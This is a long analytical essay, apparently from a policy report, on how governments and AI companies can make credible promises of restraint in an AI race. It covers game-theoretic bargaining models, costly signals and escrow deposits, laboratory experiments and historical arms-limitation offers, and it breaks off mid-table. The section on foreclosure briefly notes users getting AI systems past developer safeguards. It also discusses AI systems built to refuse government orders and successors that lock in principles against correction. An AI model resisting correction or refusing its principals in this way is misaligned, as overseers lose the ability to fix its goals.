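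The same thing can happen in the earlier bargain over a prize worth 1, with racing in place of war. The chance of disaster was 0.4 in a race and 0.1 under an agreement, and a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning would accept any share of at least 0.53. Suppose the two sides agree to give the leader a share of 0.6, and its chance of winning then rises to 0.95. It can now expect 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 from racing, but only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from keeping the agreement. It would now need a share of at least 0.57/0.9, or about 0.63, to keep the agreement.

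By then the follower can expect only 0.03 from a race, so the leader could demand up to 0.97 of the prize. A follower that foresees this will race at once, while racing is still worth 0.12 to it. The leader then gets 0.48 instead of 0.54, because it couldn't bind itself.

Fearon stresses that this can happen even if the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. The weakening side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

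The severity of the problem depends partly on who sets the terms after the shift. In Fearon's model, the stronger state makes the demands and takes all it can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the weakening state make the offers. Under Powell's assumption, the follower in the example would raise the leader's share only to 0.63 and could still expect 0.33, far more than it gets by racing.

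Powell shows that bargaining between patient states is certain to fail if the shift in power is larger than the gain from avoiding a fight. With these numbers, one side's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 0.5, such as from 0.4 to 0.95. A leader whose chance is already 0.8 can gain at most 0.2, so an agreement remains possible, but only if the follower trusts the leader not to take everything it could.

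Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A follower that agrees to slow its AI development also concedes a source of power, because the leader's lead may grow as a result.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that more power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. This problem affects even states that only want to make threats. According to Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, strong states' attempts at coercion succeed only about a third of the time, because their targets expect to be punished even if they comply.

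Fearon suggests that a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, if doing so saves it from being attacked. He thinks this may explain why states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes compensated their rivals.

### The promise not to trample

Patell and Guest apply these ideas to their proposal that the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling." They assume only that an adversary might attack first because it believes AI will make trampling possible, not that this belief is correct.

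The power shift problem weakens a promise of restraint in two ways. An adversary can watch how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, but that is poor evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties also lose their force, because a sum that would hurt the United States now might be trivial if powerful AI had made it many times richer.

Patell and Guest add a type shift problem. In signaling theory, a state's type is what it privately wants, which here means how much it wants to exploit dominance over its rivals. Standard models assume this type never changes, but voters replace governments, and officials can change their minds. An adversary may even expect officials to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

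The appendices to their paper model this as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, then the follower decides whether to attack. If the follower doesn't attack, the leader becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the appendices use letters instead. A war lowers each side's payoff by 20. Exploiting dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers the follower's payoff by 100. If the leader doesn't exploit its dominance, both get 0. A follower with no other information attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than the 20 it would lose in a war.

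To reassure the follower, the leader can make its signal costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more kinds of signal by treating when the sender incurs the cost separately from whether its later actions affect that cost. The table shows what Patell and Guest's results imply for the example.

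| Signal | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Size needed to restrain an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | now | no | no size works |
| Installment cost | later | no | no size works |
| Reducible cost | now | yes, it recovers the payment if it keeps the promise | at least 50 |

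### Staking a reputation

A government ties its hands when it makes a public vow that it would be embarrassed to break. If the embarrassment lowers its payoff by at least 50, even an aggressive leader has nothing to gain by breaking the vow. Both types of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the follower can rely on it without learning which type it faces.

The promise can reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than leave its dominance unused. It might prefer this if it expected a rival to catch up and end its dominance. In the example, it would have to expect to lose at least 20 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 70. An aggressive leader would then refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its type.

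Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment could hurt a dominant state this much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if the United States still needs something from them, and once dominant, it might not. It would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of being an admired and prosperous country. But they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own.

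Political leaders may not want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that, contrary to Schelling's account, the United States and other countries avoided binding commitments during and after the Cold War because they feared being dragged into the wrong war.

Reiter is writing about threats to fight, which can draw a government into war in a way that a promise not to attack can't. His argument therefore applies less strongly to promises of restraint. But a government might also avoid binding itself because it fears the promise would stop it from acting in an emergency.

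### Costs that a pretender would also pay

Spending money now is a bad way to show restraint in this game, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one. Reassuring the follower lets either leader avoid a war, and a restrained leader would pay up to 20 for that. An aggressive leader would pay up to 70, because it also gets to exploit its dominance. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Spending is a good way to show resolve, however, if only a determined state would think it worth the price.

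Money already spent has no effect on what the leader does next. But Patell and Guest concede that a sunk cost might strengthen a public promise, since voters may dislike a broken promise more if the government has also wasted money on it.

The result assumes that a war would be equally bad for both types of leader. If avoiding war were worth 100 to a restrained leader, it would accept a larger sunk cost than the aggressive leader's 70, and a large enough sunk cost would tell them apart. But an adversary would have to know that a restrained American government dreaded war this much, and it has no obvious way to find out.

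Installment costs are future payments that the leader has to make whatever it does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and yearly maintenance is an installment cost. Like sunk costs, these payments fail because an aggressive leader will accept them to look restrained. Quek also points out that a sender may be able to stop paying before all the installments are due. The installments are then a promise too, and a dominant state could break it along with its promise of restraint.

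### Deposits and what they have to cover

A reducible cost is one the sender incurs now and can recover later. Quek's examples mostly concern threats. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantánamo. Moving them was costly, but it lowered the cost of a war, which made his threat to fight more believable. In Patell and Guest's version, the sender instead recovers its payment by showing restraint.

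One proposal is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. Unlike reputation, a deposit doesn't depend on voters being angry about a broken promise or on other countries still having influence.

In their model, a leader that breaks its promise always loses the deposit, so the deposit only has to match the gain from cheating. If the leader might escape the penalty, the deposit has to be larger. Suppose the United States would gain $400 billion by breaking its promise, and there is an 80% chance that the holder would detect the breach and keep the deposit. The deposit must then be at least $400 billion / 0.8 = $500 billion for the expected loss to cover the gain.

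Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow, each of which would raise this figure or make the deposit ineffective. One is that a powerful United States might take its property back by force. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of losing the deposit would fall to 40% and the deposit would have to be $1 trillion. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the United States to strike the holder and the adversary at the same time.

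Another difficulty is the size of the deposit. If powerful AI made cheating ten times as profitable, the $1 trillion deposit would have to grow to $10 trillion, and no government is likely to hand over that much in advance. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or pledge things that AI can't make more plentiful. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest prized historical artifacts. But an adversary might doubt that the threat of losing them would deter a government bent on conquest.

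The last difficulty is when to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then. Patell and Guest's best answer is to deposit something the United States can go on using. It could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and operate them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise, but otherwise would never have to return them. This also avoids leaving a huge sum idle. However, the chips would have to matter to the United States when it was tempted to cheat, and a government planning to cheat would have a reason to build others at home first.

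Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability. The adversary would be fairly safe during those years and could use them to negotiate or catch up.

A deposit can also help with type shift, in which a restrained leader later turns aggressive, though the appendix on type shift partly obscures this. In that appendix, the follower should attack if the chance of such a shift is above the cost of war divided by the harm from being trampled, which is 20/100 = 20% in the example. If each American election had a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance of at least one would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three, so the promise would reassure the follower for only about two elections.

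But this calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. In the tying-hands model, such a government would keep it if the penalty were at least 50. Type shift is therefore most damaging to promises that depend on who is in office. A promise backed by a large enough deposit would survive a change of government, unless the new government valued dominance more than was assumed when the deposit was set.

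### Removing the choice

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling very difficult or impossible, even if the leader later wanted to do it. The United States could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or systems that would refuse to use those abilities even if the government told them to.

Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. An adversary would also have to be sure that the guarantee covered the systems it knew about and that the United States had no others. Even a harmless system might help invent a technology that people could then use for conquest without the system.

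The guarantee would also have to carry over to the system's successors, because AI systems already help develop new ones. Patell and Guest consider a system that would only help build successors with the same guarantee. They warn that this would conflict with safety, since developers want to be able to correct an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong. The same method could also lock in bad principles forever.

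Two speculative proposals apply to weapons. An "active shield", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its owner could try to fool it into detecting an attack, and the enemy could try to hide a real one. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest. It might be easier to agree on a simpler limit, such as making missiles disable themselves when they enter a particular country's airspace.

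Under the other mechanism, automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a legal version of this. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that shut down a country's defenses because of a false alarm would do much more harm than a mistaken return of sanctions.

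Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much of its sovereignty today, and they think it is far from obvious that it should. An adversary might also use a reliable means of commitment to extract promises that go well beyond respecting the adversary's survival.

### Measures available sooner

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no technical breakthrough. They think these might be credible together, though each is weak alone. A leader can offer private diplomatic assurances without giving anything up, so they prove little, but regular talks can show an adversary that American aims haven't changed.

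The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. This would be a public signal, although training doesn't always make a system follow its specification and someone could later change the text. The government could make changes harder by requiring a public process and limiting access to versions without the rule. Chips with built-in limits on what AI systems can do would be a stronger measure, but they might take several years to develop.

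Other measures would give more people a chance to object before an attack. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force against a foreign state, and it could close loopholes that let them keep covert operations from most members. A consultation law would need to cover attacks by AI-enabled weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill that never passed would not have covered such attacks, because it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week.

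The Defense Department could also promise fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programs that use AI. Patell and Guest note that this could backfire by suggesting that such weapons were coming. The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, but this measure offers the least protection against type shift because the next president can replace them.

These measures make an attack slower, more visible and more politically damaging for the president, which may be enough to reassure an adversary that is only moderately worried. They wouldn't physically stop a president determined to attack.

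### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest conclude that if adversaries are sure the United States will dominate and trample them, only great political effort combined with technical breakthroughs might make restraint credible. They think a more realistic adversary would doubt that dominance was possible, that the United States would achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample its rivals.

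In the example, an adversary that is certain of American dominance attacks if it thinks the United States is more than 20% likely to exploit it. If the adversary thinks dominance is only 50% likely, it attacks only if it puts the chance of exploitation above 40%. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 45%, and modest measures lower its estimate to 35%. Those measures would prevent an attack if the adversary is uncertain of American dominance, but not if it is certain.

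In the uncertain case, the adversary needs less reassurance, though the promise itself is no more believable. If AI progress makes American dominance look more likely, a promise that was once sufficient may no longer be enough. The United States would therefore do better to build up its guarantees early, while weak ones still help.

An adversary may also expect American dominance to be temporary. If so, the promise only has to hold until the adversary catches up or finds another source of strength, and that is much easier to offer than a permanent guarantee.

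### What a company could use

A company would need these mechanisms mainly for a promise to develop AI more slowly. Sunk costs don't make that promise believable either. In the first example of a leader and a follower, each got a payoff of 1 if both raced. If the follower slowed down, the leader got 3 by stopping and 4 by racing on. A leader that means to stop would therefore spend up to 2 to make the follower slow down, but one that means to cheat would spend up to 3, so it could match any signal the first would send. Heavy spending on safety research may be useful, but it doesn't prove that a company will stop.

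Deposits carry over best from governments to companies, because a company can place money with a third party under a contract that a court can enforce against whoever runs the company later. The company is therefore better protected against type shift than a government is, even though a board can dismiss a chief executive overnight. The power shift problem is also milder as long as the company remains subject to a government. The deposit would still have to exceed the value of a few months' head start, and its holder would need some way to detect secret work.

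A company can also stake its reputation with customers and employees, who can leave if it breaks its word. But investors may reward it for breaking its word, just as voters might reward a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Foreclosure is harder. Companies write their own models' specifications, so they could add a rule about sovereignty without waiting for the government. But they could also remove it, and the government might obtain a version of a model without it. Patell and Guest note that the Defense Department has already awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

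Domestic courts can make a company's promise credible to competitors at home, but they do less to reassure a foreign state. A deposit under American law could persuade an American competitor that the company will slow down. The Chinese government would have to consider that the US government might change the law and return the deposit if the US wanted the company to race.

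## Experiments on whether people believe and keep commitments

If the power shift problem is real, people who become stronger should break their promises, and people who expect this should fight before the other side becomes stronger. Political scientists have tested both predictions in the laboratory, mostly on students bargaining over small sums of money.

### Breaking a promise after gaining power

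In *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), 70 Harvard students played the leaders of two countries dividing a prize of 10 points. Country A demanded a share, and Country B could accept it or start a war that left each side with 3 points. If B accepted, A became stronger and the game moved to a second stage, in which a war would leave A with 5 points and B with 1.

In some rounds, the software held A to its first demand, while in others A could change it in the second stage. If A could change its demand and were purely selfish, it would demand 9 points in the second stage, because B could get only 1 by fighting. B should foresee this and start a war at once, even though both sides would do better under a binding agreement that gave A 6 points and B 4.

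The students behaved much as the theory predicts. When A was free to change its demand, 59% of games ended in war, compared with 20% when it wasn't. Each student played five rounds under each rule. When the rule switched, the share of games ending in war immediately rose from 22% to 67% in the group where A gained this freedom, and fell from 63% to 25% in the group where A lost it.

When A was not bound by its first offer and B accepted it anyway, A went back on it 93% of the time. By then B had little reason to resist, and it went to war after only about one in eight of these agreements.

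That is a lot of cheating, given that people in simpler experiments on dividing money tend towards an equal split. But Quek's design removed most of what might have led A to keep its promise. The players were anonymous and never faced the same opponent twice under the same rules. Quek also framed the game as an international crisis, partly to make players less generous. Earlier experiments that Quek reviews generally found that making a promise increases cooperation, though most didn't involve this kind of temptation. The 93% is therefore a fair estimate for a promise backed by neither enforcement nor reputation, and probably too pessimistic for a leader with a reputation to lose. The 20% is probably too optimistic, because no court or treaty enforces promises as reliably as software.

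Some players didn't know how much a war would cost their opponent. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) reports that this made no significant difference to how often they fought. If the result holds more widely, a leader may gain little by being open about its motives while it remains free to change its mind. But the experiment concealed only the cost of war, not whether A was the kind of opponent that would exploit its strength, which is what a follower most wants to know about a leader.

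Quek studied the records of Japan's 1941 policy meetings to see whether real leaders reason this way. Japan's leaders moved quickly towards war with the United States after a total American oil embargo threatened to weaken them. This fits the theory, but it is one case, and the embargo was also a hostile act that might have provoked them for other reasons.

Quek also tested two ways of keeping the peace without an outside enforcer. In one experiment, players could remove the temptation to cheat by restraining themselves, which is close to a leader limiting its own growth in power. They managed this in only half the cases, and there was significantly less conflict in those. The restraint may not explain all of that reduction, since the pairs that managed it may have been readier to settle anyway.

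The other experiment added a third party that would benefit if the first two fought, and wars became much rarer. But when the third party was a rival of only one of them, the stronger player took advantage of the weaker one's position by giving it worse final offers. An AI company or state that fears a third competitor might likewise avoid a ruinous contest without getting fair terms.

### When both sides expect a long future

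People who expect to meet again often cooperate more, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested a situation in which a long future should instead reduce cooperation.

In this game, player A offered player B a share of a dollar in each round. If B refused, both paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar for that round and every later one. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only a 30% chance in later rounds. After each round, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for one group of 36 students and a 70% chance for another.

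With a 70% chance of continuing, the game lasts 3.33 rounds on average, so refusing the first offer is worth 0.7 × $3.33 − $0.20 = $2.13 to B. Even if A offers the entire dollar in the first round, accepting is worth just $1.56, because a selfish A will offer only 24 cents a round once B is weak. A can't promise to be generous later, so no first offer is high enough. With a 30% chance of continuing, refusing is worth only $0.80, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

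In the second half of the sessions, when the students had some practice, B refused 61% of first offers of 70 cents or more in the long game and 35% in the short one, even though offers in the long game were more generous on average. Across offers of all sizes, the difference was smaller (63% against 51%) and could plausibly be due to chance.

The students didn't follow the theory exactly. In the long game, B should have refused every offer but accepted nearly four in ten of the generous ones. In the short game, A offered only 63 cents on average, less than the minimum B should have accepted, so many of the refusals there had nothing to do with fear of the future. Tingley found that behavior moved closer to the predictions with experience, and suggests that this might happen sooner with people used to shifting power. Only students took part, however, so applying this to leaders is a guess.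 McBride and Skaperdas (2009) also found more conflict when players were more likely to continue, in an independent experiment with a different game.

This complicates using reputation as a stake, which depends on future dealings between the leader and its rivals. The longer those dealings last, the more a weakened follower can lose. A company that expects to trail a competitor for a year or two has much less reason to fight than a state that expects a rival to dominate it for decades. Tingley's players also had no way to bind themselves, so the experiment is evidence of the problem but doesn't test any remedy.

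### What senders pay and what receivers notice

A costly signal helps only if the other side draws the right conclusion from it. Quek tested this in two games, one online and one in a laboratory, in which some players could pay to back up a threat. Given the payoffs, only determined players should in theory have paid, so their opponents should have taken the payment as proof of determination.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly gave some players a strong reason to fight. These players were much more likely than others to pay to make a threat, so paying was an accurate signal. But opponents were about as likely to back down whether or not the threat had cost anything, so the senders wasted their money. Quek calls this a gap between senders and receivers. Free threats made 51% of the internet players and 56% of the laboratory players back down.

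In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) ran an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the higher-effort promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't say they believed these promises were more reliable, so it isn't clear why they trusted them more. Bradley's recipients responded to effort that apparently wasn't informative, whereas receivers in Quek's games ignored a cost that was. Bradley's result is more worrying for followers in an AI race, because the effort is spent whether or not the promise is kept, and a leader that means to cheat can make it too.

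The kind of cost may also matter. Quek compared the four kinds described earlier in a 2017 survey of 1,707 American adults. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that its threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

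| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a small cost made threats no more credible than no cost at all. High sunk and tied-hands costs did make threats more credible, while the effect of a high installment cost was too small to distinguish from chance. A small cost may suggest that the sender isn't determined enough to bear a larger one. If people judge promises the same way, a leader that makes a token sacrifice for safety may gain nothing by it.

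Reducible costs were the only kind for which even a small cost helped, and Quek concludes that they can work when the others don't. That seems encouraging for deposits, but the survey gives little reason to think that a deposit would convince people more than an equally large penalty for breaking a promise. The four threats in the first column all cost nothing, yet their ratings differ by up to 1.34 points, which must come mainly from the wording. The reducible cost started from the lowest rating, so it had the most room to improve. At a cost of 10 it was almost exactly as credible as tying hands, and at a cost of 2 slightly less so.

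Respondents also knew exactly what the signal cost and had no history with either country. In other experiments from the 2013 thesis, Quek found that people took a threat less seriously when it would be expensive to carry out or when it clashed with the country's earlier behavior. In a scenario based on the Korean War, an American threat was much more credible when the scenario left out Washington's earlier signs that it would not defend South Korea. A leader that promises to slow down while ordering more chips might face both kinds of doubt, because slowing down is expensive and the orders clash with the promise.

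Most of this research concerns threats, and people may be harder to convince of a promise. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found a negativity bias in how they judged foreign states' signals. Respondents readily took aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility. Spending that makes a threat convincing could make a promise less convincing if it mainly shows that the sender is determined to get its way.

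There is some evidence that officials read signals much as the public does. Quek cites a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a highly elite sample and a national sample responded similarly to costly signals. But answering a survey is easier than deciding whether to trust a rival, because survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong.

### A commitment that rivals see imperfectly

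A leader can bind itself completely and still fail to persuade a follower that can't clearly see the commitment. In 1995, the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a tiny chance of the follower misreading the leader's move can, in theory, eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose the leader moves first and makes an irreversible choice to stop or keep racing. The follower then chooses to slow down or race. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second. All the payoffs are invented.

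| | Follower slows down | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Leader races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. If the follower can see that move, the leader gets 3 by stopping and 1 by racing, so the leader stops.

Now suppose the follower relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will stop, it will treat any report of racing as an error and slow down anyway. The leader can then race and get a payoff of 4. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is sure to stop, and unless the players randomize, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

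Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that an equilibrium with some randomness can restore almost all of the leader's advantage. In this example, the leader stops 99% of the time. The follower always slows down after a report that the leader has stopped, and slows down about two thirds of the time after a report that the leader has raced. The leader's expected payoff is 2.99, almost as much as if the follower could see the leader's choice perfectly.

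Real governments and companies are unlikely to randomize this precisely, but they may not need to. Bagwell's result depends on a follower that trusts the leader so much that it ignores any report of racing. A little distrust makes the commitment work, because the follower then pays attention to the evidence. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is of a type that always races, and reports are 99% accurate, a report of racing will lead it to race too. An ordinary leader then gets 2.97 by stopping and 1.03 by racing, so it stops.

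The more the follower already trusts the leader, the more accurate reports must be for the follower to act on a bad one. A follower with 10% doubt will act on a bad report only if reports are right more than 90% of the time. With 1% doubt, that threshold rises to 99%.

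## Past arms races in which the side ahead offered limits

In five cases from the twentieth century, a state that was ahead by some measure offered to build fewer weapons, stop testing them or give them up. These governments had much more at stake than players in a laboratory, who risk a few dollars and never have to defend their choices to voters or generals. Historians can often learn from the archives how the rival state took the offer.

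| Case | Who was ahead | What it offered | How rivals could check | How they answered | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Britain, by about 60% in modern battleships | to skip a year's ships if Germany did | battleships took years to build in shipyards | Germany refused | it never began |
| Washington, 1921–22 | the United States in capacity to build, Britain in ships afloat | to scrap about 846,000 tons of ships if others scrapped theirs | shipyards, and a duty to report | Britain and Japan accepted, with changes | until the end of 1936 |
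| Baruch Plan, 1946 | the United States, the only nuclear power | to give up its bombs once controls worked | an international agency would own or inspect everything | the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order | it never began |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | the United States, in number of warheads | to stop testing, and in 1963 to stop only in the atmosphere | from a distance, except underground | a Soviet return to testing in 1961, then a treaty | almost three years; the treaty is still in force |
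| Biological weapons, 1969 | the United States, with a large and advanced program | to destroy its weapons whatever others did | hardly at all | the Soviet Union signed a ban and broke it | the American limit still holds |

### A holiday from building battleships

Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, made Germany an offer in Parliament on March 18, 1912. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13*, the official record of the debate, Britain had been aiming for 60% more "Dreadnoughts", the most modern battleships, than Germany. Churchill said Britain would start building two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing program. If Germany started no new ships in a given year, Britain would start none either. He suggested doing this in 1913, when he expected Germany to start three and Britain five.

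The table adds up the six-year building programs he described. The last row assumes that both sides skip 1913.

| Germany's program | German ships begun | British ships begun | British margin | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existing law | 12 | 21 | 9 | 1.75 |
| two extra ships | 14 | 25 | 11 | 1.79 |
| three extra ships | 15 | 27 | 12 | 1.80 |
| two extra ships, with a holiday in 1913 | 11 | 20 | 9 | 1.82 |

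Building more ships could only put Germany further behind Britain. The proposed naval holiday, a pause in shipbuilding by both countries, would have left the ratio between their fleets almost unchanged. But Churchill told Parliament that navies should compare their strength in war by the difference in ship numbers, and by that measure accepting would have narrowed Germany's deficit by two ships.

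Churchill's offer required little trust. He said Britain didn't normally begin its ships until Germany had started its own, so he could wait to see whether the German shipyards stayed empty. Germany could also have resumed building if British ships appeared.

German leaders refused for other reasons. The Kaiser replied that such a holiday "would only be possible between allies" (Maurer 2014). Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, publicly rejected it in February 1914. Before it would consider limits on its fleet, Germany wanted a political understanding that would improve its strategic position. Tirpitz thought the British wanted to stop Germany from becoming a world power.

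He had some reason to think so. The Spectator reported in 1913 that Churchill ruled out ever letting another navy come close enough in strength to restrict British policy. In private, Churchill wrote that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". Even if the Germans believed Churchill's offer, they could still dislike it because it would have left Britain permanently ahead.

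The offer also helped Churchill at home. Many of his fellow Liberals hated spending money on battleships, and he told colleagues that a German refusal would help him defend the expense. An offer that benefits the side making it even if the other side refuses is weak evidence of good faith. But Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, and the German ambassador told Berlin the same.

Tirpitz worried that the offer might win support in the German parliament, where the largest party opposed a bigger navy. In 1914 Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz at a regatta in Kiel and propose, among other things, mutual inspections to reduce spying. The British foreign secretary and prime minister stopped Churchill from going, and war broke out that summer.

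### Scrapping ships that Congress might not have finished

The next naval race involved the United States, Britain and Japan. When the Washington Conference opened on November 12, 1921, Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States had the money and the shipyards to overtake it. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates with a list of the ships each country should scrap. He also proposed that no country start building a new battleship or battle cruiser for ten years.

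The tonnage in the table comes from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), and the figure for new American ships comes from The Spectator (1921). The totals and shares are calculated from these figures.

| Country | New ships, in tons when complete | Older ships, in tons | Total | Share of all scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 228,000 | 846,000 | 45% |
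| Britain | 172,000 | 411,000 | 583,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 289,000 | 160,000 | 449,000 | 24% |

The United States offered to scrap new ships that alone totaled more than the 500,000 tons of capital ships it would eventually be allowed. It had already spent more than $330 million on these ships, and some were over 80% complete, while Britain's four new ships were still being planned.

Hughes argued that if the United States finished its ships, others would build ships to match them, and the race would go on for as long as anyone could pay. After the war, Americans were also tired of paying for warships. In May 1921, at the urging of Senator William Borah, the Senate voted without dissent for talks with Britain and Japan on naval cuts. According to *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes* in The National Interest, public and congressional pressure added arms reduction to an agenda that had originally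 covered only Asia and the Pacific.

Congress might therefore never have paid for the fleet that would have put the United States ahead, even though the country could afford it. Hughes was giving up less than it would seem from the tonnage, but his rivals couldn't count on Congress to stop the program.

Hughes publicly named the ships the United States would scrap instead of making a general promise of restraint. Keeping them after the others agreed would have been embarrassing, and a navy that scraps a battleship needs years to replace it. But he offered to scrap them only if Britain and Japan also scrapped ships, and said that no power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

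Japan welcomed the chance to be safe at sea without paying for a new generation of capital ships, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. But its navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60%. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On November 28 Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 60% as a last resort, so the Americans knew they could hold out for it. In the earlier example of two sides dividing a prize, this is like knowing the largest share the follower will concede. Reading the cables helped the United States get a better deal, but a deal was possible without it.

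In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without such bases, a larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan. Unlike Churchill's offer to Germany, this agreement gave a partial foreclosure guarantee, because the Americans could not have built the bases quickly if they changed their minds.

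The Washington Naval Treaty of February 6, 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was therefore 5:5:3. There were no international inspectors, but the parties had to tell each other when they replaced a ship, and a new battleship was hard to hide.

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The powers couldn't agree on those, largely because France objected to the limits on submarines. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. The navies soon began competing to build cruisers of that size, and a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited their numbers. Some countries also built cruisers heavier than they admitted, because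 outsiders could count ships more easily than weigh them.

Hughes didn't propose limits on naval aircraft. He said they weren't practical because countries could readily adapt commercial planes for naval use. Aircraft later did more than any other weapon to make the battleship obsolete.

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits ended on December 31, 1936. Officers who resented the ratio had by then gained much more influence in Tokyo. Patell and Guest worry that a leader's aims may change after it makes a promise, but here the follower's aims changed. The treaty had still stopped most battleship construction for well over a decade.

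### Who would disarm first

In 1946 the United States had a complete monopoly on nuclear weapons, a lead no country in a naval race ever had. Scientists and officials had been debating since 1944 how to prevent a nuclear arms race. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's chosen representative, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and had penalties for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

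Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

The quarrel is easier to understand by asking what would have happened if the process had broken down after its first step.

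| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | a survey of uranium and other resources, including Soviet ones | the destruction of all bombs |
| United States after a breakdown | keeps its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | has no bombs, but still knows how to make them |
| Soviet Union after a breakdown | has given up its secrets and has no bomb | has given up nothing and can go on working in secret |

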